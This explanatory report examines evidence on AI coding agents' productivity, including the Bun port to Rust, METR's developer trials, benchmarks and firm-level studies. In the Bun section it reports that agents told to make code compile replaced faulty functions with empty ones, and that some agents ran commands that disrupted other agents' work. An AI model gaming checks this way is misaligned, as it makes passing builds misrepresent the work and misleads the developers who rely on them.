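Settling every detail in advance would take too long. Writing a decision down saves time if it takes less time than leaving it to the agent would add on average. In an invented example, stating the refund rule takes 2 minutes. Without the rule, the agent guesses wrong 20% of the time, and each wrong guess takes 45 minutes to find and fix, so leaving it out adds 9 minutes on average. Leaving out the button's colour carries a 10% chance of a 3-minute fix, which adds 18 seconds on average, so the agent may as well guess.

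How well agents guess is hard to measure. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects set criteria for whether they would merge a change, covering its design as well as its correctness. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. A solution earns partial credit if it meets the essential criteria and nothing otherwise, so the score isn't the share of tasks completed. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, but the overall score doesn't separate those failures from ordinary bugs.

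The refactoring benchmark CodeTaste is better evidence that detail matters, because agents scored far higher with a detailed description than with a hint. Neither benchmark measures the time a developer would spend writing the description, so a higher score doesn't translate directly into hours saved.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Developers who want to reproduce an existing program can answer most questions of this kind by running it. A *port* rewrites a program in another language or for another system while keeping its behaviour. The largest well-documented port by agents is of Bun, which runs and tests JavaScript programs and is downloaded over 22 million times a month.

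*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's code from Zig to Rust. In Zig, programmers free memory themselves. Forgetting to do so leaks memory, and doing so too early can crash the program. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner.

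| | The Bun port |
|---|---|
| Original code | 535,496 lines in 1,448 files |
| Start to merge | 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026 |
| Human time | About 3 hours on a guide, then one engineer monitoring for most of the 11 days |
| Model usage | About $165,000 at list prices |
| Tests at merge | All passed on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted |
| Regressions known by 8 July | 19, all fixed |
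| Sumner's estimate by hand | Three engineers for about a year |

Sumner first discussed with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. A second document listed when the program could safely free each piece of memory. One agent then translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections. In Sumner's example, the reviewing agent saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

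As many as 64 agents worked at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they translated all the files in about two days, but none of the code worked yet. Most of the remaining time went into fixing about 16,000 compiler errors, then crashes and failing tests.

The test suite was in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged against either version of Bun. The programmer Simon Willison considers this crucial, because agents could use the tests to check their own work. On the first full automated run, 972 of roughly 4,170 test files failed, but two days later 23 did.

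When instructed to make the code compile, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones. Others ran commands that interfered with other agents' work. Sumner mostly changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. One new rule required reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

### How much time the port saved

Sumner didn't record total working hours, but even at 12 hours a day, 11 days would come to 132 hours. Three engineers working 1,800 hours each would spend about 5,400 hours, roughly forty times as many. At the $300,000 a year that OpenAI assumed for an engineer in the Asana comparison, three engineer-years would cost $900,000, over five times the price of the model usage.

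The forty-fold figure is too favourable because work continued after the merge. The stable release came out 14 weeks later, on 20 August (Bun, 2026). Five people signed the announcement. If all five had worked only on the port from the start of May, it would have taken about 1.5 engineer-years, half of Sumner's estimate for doing it by hand. The real figure is probably well below that, because the release also included many new features. Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years is just as uncertain, and Sumner's employer sells the model.

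Sumner also writes that the team would never have spent a year on the port, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features. As with the old issues in .NET, much of the gain was therefore work that would otherwise not have been done, rather than time saved.

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. One was a check on whether a file had the right position in a list. In simplified form:

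```text
Zig:    assert(insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:   debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
```

Both lines add the file to the list and then check its position. But Rust drops `debug_assert!` lines completely when it builds a program for release, so the released version never added the file, although the test version worked. As a result, some web pages failed to update while a developer was editing them.

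Critics think the port achieved less than its authors claim. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written shortly before the stable release, the developer Tero Piirainen lists six weeks of missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. He also doubts that the port made Bun safer. Rust code marked `unsafe` can do things the compiler can't check, and the port had about 13,000 places marked this way. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI produced a week after the merge, found errors even in some functions marked as safe. It proposed steps that would reduce the number of unsafe places to about 4,000.

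The port did fix some of the problems that prompted it. In one test, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory after 2,000 builds, and the new one used 609. By early July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release. Prisma, an outside company that runs the Rust version in production, found that it helped and was easier to contribute to. Prisma also says the unsafe code still needs auditing and people need to rework the translated code in pieces they can understand.

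### Security flaws that the tests did not cover

*How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (Faulkner) describes a smaller project of this kind at Cloudflare, which runs websites for other companies. In February 2026, one engineer used a model to reproduce Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, for about $1,100 in model usage. Some customers were already using the result, vinext, when Cloudflare announced it.

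Within days, the security company Hacktron was looking for security flaws. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) points out that most of the project's tests checked whether the software did what it should. Security flaws usually let someone do what they shouldn't, and a test catches such a flaw only if somebody anticipated it. The web shop's order endpoint, for example, doesn't check who is making the request, but it passes every test in which customers open their own orders.

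Cloudflare staff told the consultancy Forrester that the agents had repeated known security flaws from Next.js. One staff member suggests in Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* that changing the instructions would have greatly improved security. A list of flaws already fixed in the original would be an obvious addition to the specification for any port.

### Rebuilding a program without its source code

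Bun's agents could read the original code and translate it file by file. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, agents can't see the original code. They can run the original program and read its documentation and some example tests, but they have no internet access and have to devise the structure themselves.

The benchmark has 25 programs, and an agent solves one only if its version passes every test. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agents so they can't pass by storing the expected answers.

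The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports the results from June 2026, before stronger models came out. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. Epoch AI estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have managed about 30%. No model solved any of the largest programs, though failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

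Requiring a perfect result makes the models look worse than many users would find them. In the best-known case, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best rebuilt versions failed one test out of 2,001, for a rarely used command that edits dates, so the task doesn't strictly count as solved. A biologist might never notice that failure, though the same failure rate could be unacceptable in a payment system.

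The models may have seen the original programs in training, since all but a few are public. Epoch AI checked for memorised code and found that models rebuilt some programs without any sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others despite signs of it. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have helped the models.

The estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is too wide to give a precise saving. It also covers only writing the code. In MirrorCode, the original program's behaviour is correct by definition, so nobody has to decide what the software should do, as someone must for most new software.

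### Working in languages new to the developer

Agents also let developers produce code in languages they haven't used before. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 GitHub users who started using Claude Code between April 2025 and January 2026, comparing developers who had just started with others who had not yet started. Xu works at GitHub, and Quispe was a research associate there and at Microsoft. Before adopting Claude Code, developers worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month, counting months with no public activity as zero.

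| Estimated increase in languages per month | Month of first use | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commits | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Only commits without Claude as co-author | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Languages the developer had not used since January 2024 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Excluding Claude's own commits still leaves about two-thirds of the initial rise. Some of the remaining commits may also involve AI, since other tools often leave no trace.

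The timing is a bigger problem. Developers may install Claude Code because they have already decided to start a project in a language they don't know, such as Rust. Commits also rose from about 11 a month to about 46, and more work naturally involves more languages. Quispe and Xu therefore treat their results as associations. But they found that specialists, who had used few languages before, started two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists, which a general burst of activity wouldn't explain.

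Their explanation is that an agent makes some projects worthwhile that a developer would otherwise have turned down. For a language in which the developer has no skill at all, their model simplifies to

gain from delegating = *λ* × *a* × *z* − *c*

Here *λ* is the share of the work the agent does, *z* is how good the agent is, and *a* is the developer's ability to specify the task and check the result. The costs *c* include checking, computing and the risk of errors. If *a* is zero, the developer gains nothing, however good the agent is. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but the ports support it. Sumner's work was mostly writing the guide, correcting the agents' instructions and comparing samples of the old and new code.

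The study counts the languages in which people deliver code, which may include some they could not write unaided. Developers working in such a language can say what a program should do and try it out, but they can't check everything by reading the code. To spot the fault in Bun's `debug_assert!` line, a reviewer had to know that Rust would leave the line out of the released program. Someone new to Rust would have had to rely on the tests, which had passed.

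## Experienced maintainers on their own code: the METR trials

Coding agents can save the most time when developers would struggle to write the code themselves, for instance because they don't know the language. Maintainers who have worked on one codebase for years can make most changes quickly by hand, so agents have less time to save. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with such maintainers, who took longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster. A second trial, begun in August 2025, suggests that newer tools do save time, but the saving is hard to measure because many developers were by then unwilling to work without AI.

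### How the early-2025 trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the codebases were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines, and the developers had contributed to them for five years.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and tried to split longer jobs into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. If so, they chose the tool, usually Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they couldn't use even AI autocomplete. Together, the developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

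Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive by splitting one change into several pull requests. The tasks were real work on familiar code, unlike the small web server in the first Copilot trial. Developers recorded their own hours, including time spent on corrections after code review. The total left out the reviewer's time. This omission may matter more with agents, since *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found longer review times after firms adopted agents.

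On average, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. But chance had put slightly harder tasks in that group, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other group. The researchers adjusted for this with the following model:

ln(time) = *a* + *b* × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + *d* × ln(forecast time without AI)

The last term accounts for difficulty, and e^*b* is the ratio of the time a task takes with AI allowed to the time it takes without. The estimate was 1.19, meaning tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

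### What the developers thought had happened

On average, the developers had expected AI to save time. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and most of them expected the same.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
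| Measured | +19% |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. They gave that estimate once, for all their tasks together, and none of them had done the same task with and without AI.

AI did not slow the developers down on the tasks where they expected the largest time savings, of at least a third. They seem to have known which tasks suited AI but overestimated how much it would help with all of them. Such optimism can waste time, because a developer who believes a tool is helping has no reason to stop using it.

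Developers' impressions are also more positive than measurements in the wider literature. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on coding assistants and productivity. Of 90 results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. Of 77 objective results, such as measured times or pull request counts, 55% were positive and 14% negative.

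The review compares only the direction of the effects, because the studies measured productivity in too many ways to average the sizes. Many of the results also come from the same papers, so Wittig and colleagues call their statistical test exploratory. Part of the difference may come from questionnaire wording, since a developer who disagrees that a tool "improved" their productivity could mean either that it made no difference or that it made things worse.

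### Where the time went

Most developers recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 84 hours that met their quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often.

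Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the developers' time, and waiting for it took 4%. On a 119-minute task, together they took roughly 15 minutes, which can't explain the whole slowdown even if AI saved no time on coding.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggested changes, and often read, tested or edited the others before rejecting them. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the code and wrote a solution by hand. All of the developers reported having to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often needed to make major changes.

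The projects' high standards probably made this worse. In preliminary tests on several of these projects, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change, but it typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke style rules. A maintainer still had to fix these problems before anyone would merge the change.

Developers also slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as a commit) thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving them. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a codebase, saw no way for an agent to do better there.

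Some of what maintainers know is also hard to put into a prompt. In the web shop, only a colleague remembered the connection between the date format and the accounting program. One developer in the trial described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd requirement for compatibility with older versions, which the model had no information about.

### Objections to the result

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code and unreliable AI output. They found evidence against six, and the other nine were unclear. Several of their checks tested whether flawed measurements explained the 19% slowdown.

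| Possible problem | Check | Extra time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their hours | Used the length of the screen recordings | 25%, compared with 24% from reported hours on the same tasks |
| Some developers failed to finish assigned tasks | Kept only developers who had no such tasks | 21% |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Kept only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
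| Some pull requests had not had a review | Assumed an extra hour of later work for one group and none for the other | 14% to 23% |
| METR had assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method | Left them out | 20% |

Developers also mostly followed the rules. In the recordings METR checked, they used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed and on 3 of the 54 where it was prohibited.

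Critics often object that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues reply that previous Cursor users slowed down about as much as the others, and that there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the tools take a long time to master or this person had become slower without them.

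The replies to two other objections are weaker. Developers knew they were in a study of AI, and several said this sometimes led them to use it when it wasn't productive. They may also have done more on each task when AI was allowed. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast size of the task, though the difference could be due to chance. Developers who said AI had made their tasks grow slowed down less than the others, which is some evidence that larger tasks don't explain the slowdown. But the groups were small, and the researchers warn against relying on any single comparison of this kind.

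The trial is also a narrow basis for claims about other developers. The interval of 2% to 39% reflects the uncertainty in this one experiment, with these 16 people and their projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, allows for similar trials giving different results. It estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average. In one version of its model, the average effect ranges from 55% less time to 193% more. A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis takes that figure from collections of medical and economic experiments. The exact range depends on that choice, but caution about generalizing from one trial is reasonable.

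Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slowed most developers. They think even early-2025 tools could have saved a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better tools to help experienced maintainers on their own code too. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, so the 19% slowdown was measured with tools that developers have since replaced.

### The second trial and the people who stayed out

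METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the trial's data do not reliably show how much AI now helps developers. The trial had 57 developers, 143 codebases and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers came from the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) estimated AI's effect separately for the two groups.

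| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither new estimate is clearly different from zero. The change among returning developers looks large, but it leaves out six of the original 16, and those who returned chose their tasks differently than before.

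In the first trial, developers were willing to do half their tasks without AI. By late 2025, more of them refused, so the later trial lost people who expected AI to help them most. In a survey, 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

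An invented example shows how much withholding tasks from a trial can change the measured saving. A developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. Over all ten, the time falls from 40 hours to 29, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer keeps those last three out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

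METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem by giving developers less reason to put up with working by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

Agents made it harder for developers to decide how much time to report for a task. If a developer spends five minutes giving an agent instructions and then works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, the task has taken five minutes of attention but 45 minutes by the clock. The trial also tested one task at a time, so it could miss the benefit of running several agents at once.

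METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analyses the published data and finds that AI saved about 6% of the time over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing half resembled the most favourable part of the sample. This gave a saving of about 20%, a rough illustration that deliberately leans towards large savings. Even so, the real figure could be higher, because a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two may have no equivalent among the tasks developers submitted.

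### Three times as fast, but less than three times as valuable

Researchers can run a survey without persuading anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked instead about the value of their work, respondents gave lower answers, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times across three versions of the question. In one version, they estimated how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

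The exact figures are doubtful, for good reasons. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

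Respondents also thought that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first trial was under way then, and its experienced maintainers were overestimating how much AI helped them. The survey respondents were different people, and they estimated value instead of time, so both results can be right. But their estimate is weak evidence, because they made it a year later from memory and the maintainers misjudged the tools even while using them.

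### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The difference between speed and value does not have to be a mistake. When AI makes some work faster, people do more of it, an effect called *task substitution*. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define three ways to measure the gain:

- *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster people could do the tasks they chose before they had AI.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is how many times longer the tasks they choose with AI would take without it.
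- *Uplift in value* is how many times more valuable their work becomes when they can choose their tasks again.

An engineer might spend an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. If AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents, and the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, the day now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

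With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33% (8/6 = 1.33). Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The gain in value depends on the assumed worth of a pull request relative to a document. If value is the square root of documents × pull requests, it rises 41%, from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66.

The three figures differ more as AI gets better at one kind of work. The second column of results below is for a pull request that used to take five hours and now takes one.

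| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value | +41% | +124% |
| New tasks | +50% | +200% |

All the figures in a column describe the same engineer using the same tool, so someone who says AI has tripled their speed may be right about this week's tasks even though the value of their work has risen by much less.

Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the gain in value lies between the other two under certain conditions. Among them, doubling every kind of output must double the total value, and people must choose the most valuable mix of tasks. But the first trial suggests that many developers misjudge how much AI helps, which may lead them to choose the wrong mix. If they do, the value of their work could rise by less than the uplift on old tasks.

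The new-task measure is most misleading for what Cunningham and Whitfill call a *Cadillac task*, one that people do only because it now takes less work. The web shop's developer might ask an agent for an animated map of last year's orders. Making the map by hand would have taken two weeks, so by this measure the agent saves nearly two weeks. But the shop had managed without a map and would never have paid for two weeks of work to get one.

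One of the two authors started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each would have taken months to build by hand, but that doesn't measure what the apps were worth. Their value to him was probably modest, since he hadn't thought such apps worth the effort even after earlier tools made them easier to build. Other jobs that nobody would have done by hand can be very valuable. Bun's port to Rust, for instance, fixed crashes and memory leaks in a program that many people use.

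### Estimates from transcripts and pull requests

Task substitution also affects estimates based on what developers do with agents. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR measured the time staff actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message. The ratio of estimated time without AI to time spent ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven staff.

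METR treats these ratios as rough upper limits on productivity gains. In a check against 34 human estimates, the model was typically within a factor of two or three, and its errors were mostly overestimates. Several staff members also estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their figures were lower than the model's. The recorded time spent may also be too low, because most of a half hour spent reading an agent's code without typing goes uncounted.

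Many of the tasks would not have existed without AI. METR looked at eight pull requests by one staff member, who would not have done about half of that work by hand. The person with the highest ratio ran at least 2.3 main agents at a time on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, but it makes it easier to start work of little value.

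The ratios also leave out the rest of the working day. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent, four times as fast as by hand, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, or 2.5 times as long. But if the researcher also spent half of an eight-hour day coding before AI, the work from that earlier day would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, a speed-up of only 1.6 by Amdahl's law.

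Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public codebase of OpenAI's Codex. Three models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8.2% of those days, compared with 2.0% a year earlier.

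Few people can have worked that much by hand, so the increase is a sign that agents were doing more. The figures are imprecise. The 2.0% is two days out of 101, and the share was only about 1% in the second half of 2025. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. A week's work could also be counted as a single day's if the contributor saved it all in one commit. Epoch AI describes its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

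### METR's measurements in late 2026

METR has not published another trial of developers working with and without AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released that November, examines how fast a whole company improves its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The estimate is also weak evidence of hours saved, because developers' time is only one of several things that determine how quickly models improve.

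METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of the second trial's problems. Everyone worked on the same task, making a script for training a model run faster, so nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that took the others eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, which should make it easier to find participants but also means the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand.

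## From more code to more software: where the gains shrink

Timing a task shows whether developers finish it sooner, but software is useful only once a team has released it and somebody runs it. Several large studies from 2026 also measured AI's effect after the coding task is done. They found that code increased much more than finished software, and that code review is one of the stages where the gain shrinks.

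### Gains at each stage, from lines to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who had not, and compared how their output changed. Developers often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, so the matched developer also had to have opened a pull request on the comparison date. The researchers took the matched developers' data from exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users may have been using AI without leaving any public trace.

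The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Projects" are the separate codebases a developer contributed to in a week.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
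| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

In round numbers, developers who use all three kinds of tool would make 180% more commits, work on 50% more projects and publish 30% more releases. The main exception to this pattern of shrinking gains is that agents working alone increased pull requests more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

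The sums are less reliable than the separate columns because they combine results from different people. The autocomplete users subscribed in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025, so nobody observed a single group gaining 180%. The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. This matters because supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

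Adopters may also differ from their matches in unmeasured ways. To estimate how much this could bias the results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI. After 21 to 30 weeks, these developers made 23% more commits than their matches. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, so 23% is a rough upper limit on the bias. It is far below the 109% increase for supervised agents, but not far below the 36% for autocomplete.

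The estimate for releases is the least reliable because it excludes most developers, who had published none beforehand. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% or less among those who adopted Codex or GitHub's supervised agent.

### A model of production in stages

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. Lines become files, files become commits, and so on up to releases. At the web shop, an agent can write the code for twice as many features, but somebody still has to check each one and decide whether to release it.

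Suppose that code and human work have equal weight at one stage. Let *a* be the amount of code compared with before, while human work stays the same. With an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, the stage produces

output = (0.5 × *a*^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3)

The elasticity measures how easily code can replace human work. At zero, the stage needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra code adds nothing without more human work. At high values, plenty of code can make up for a lack of reviewing. An elasticity of 0.25 is close to fixed proportions and gives the exponent in the formula, (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.

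If the code doubles, the bracket becomes 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and output is 0.5625^(−1/3) = 1.21, a gain of 21%. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and output is 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26. Doubling the code therefore already achieves most of the 26% that any amount of code could bring. (With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula turns into Amdahl's law, and the limit would be 100%.)

Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but the values that best fit the autocomplete data are a weight of about 0.75 for the previous stage's output and an elasticity of about 0.25. Doubling the code then raises output by 43% at the next stage, and the limit is 59%. But a line of code has five more stages to go through, and the gain shrinks at each of them. Starting from autocomplete's 228% more lines, these values give the following:

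| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Measured | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |

The close match is weak support for the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to fit these same five numbers. Applying the values to agents is more informative. If a tool helped only with writing lines of code, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so they probably help with later stages too.

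The model also assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. Developers who save an hour of coding can spend it on reviewing, so output could rise by more than the model predicts.

### More new apps, but no larger audience

A released app still has to attract users. Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps in several online stores, excluding those from large companies such as Apple and Google. They also added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months.

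| | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 | Total use of new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | Flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after a long decline) | about 60,000 | Flat |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | Falling, as before |

SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase in new programs. In Apple's App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

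The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to look for apps. The data can't separate these explanations. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps brought users little benefit. That is plausible, but those apps are too narrow a test of AI's value. The figures leave out work such as using agents to fix bugs in a popular app from 2019, and software that companies write for their own staff.

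### Finished work and jobs at 718 companies

Chen and Stratton used internal company data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells a tool for tracking the work of engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all.

| Change after a firm adopts | Autocomplete and chat | Agents |
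|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%* | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%* | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small increase* | Small increase* |

An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The firms track their work in a program called Jira. They close a task once its code is running for users, and an "epic" once a whole feature or project is complete. Neither the number of closed tasks nor the number of closed epics rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. A smaller gain is still possible, and many companies would value finishing 5% or 10% more work.

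The count would miss a gain if each task had become larger. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found that the average predicted time did not change. This suggests that tasks probably did not become larger, though the predictions could miss improvements that nobody recorded in the task.

Firms also choose when to adopt AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm's output is growing. That is reasonable, although an ambitious firm can speed up legal approval. The effect on people who use agents is probably larger than 23%, since the estimates average over everyone at a firm.

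In firms with agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of pull requests needed revision. Chen and Stratton call this a review bottleneck. A longer queue could explain the delay but not the extra revisions, so the changes probably needed more work too. Describing an earlier version of the study, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Quality could have held up even if the changes needed more work, provided reviewers caught the problems.

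Data from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code automatically, are consistent with this. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, 28 million CircleCI runs show a lot of activity on developers' own branches but flat or falling throughput on the main version. O'Reilly also reports that Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code and tests rarely slows the team down any more, but that verification, code review and security now do.

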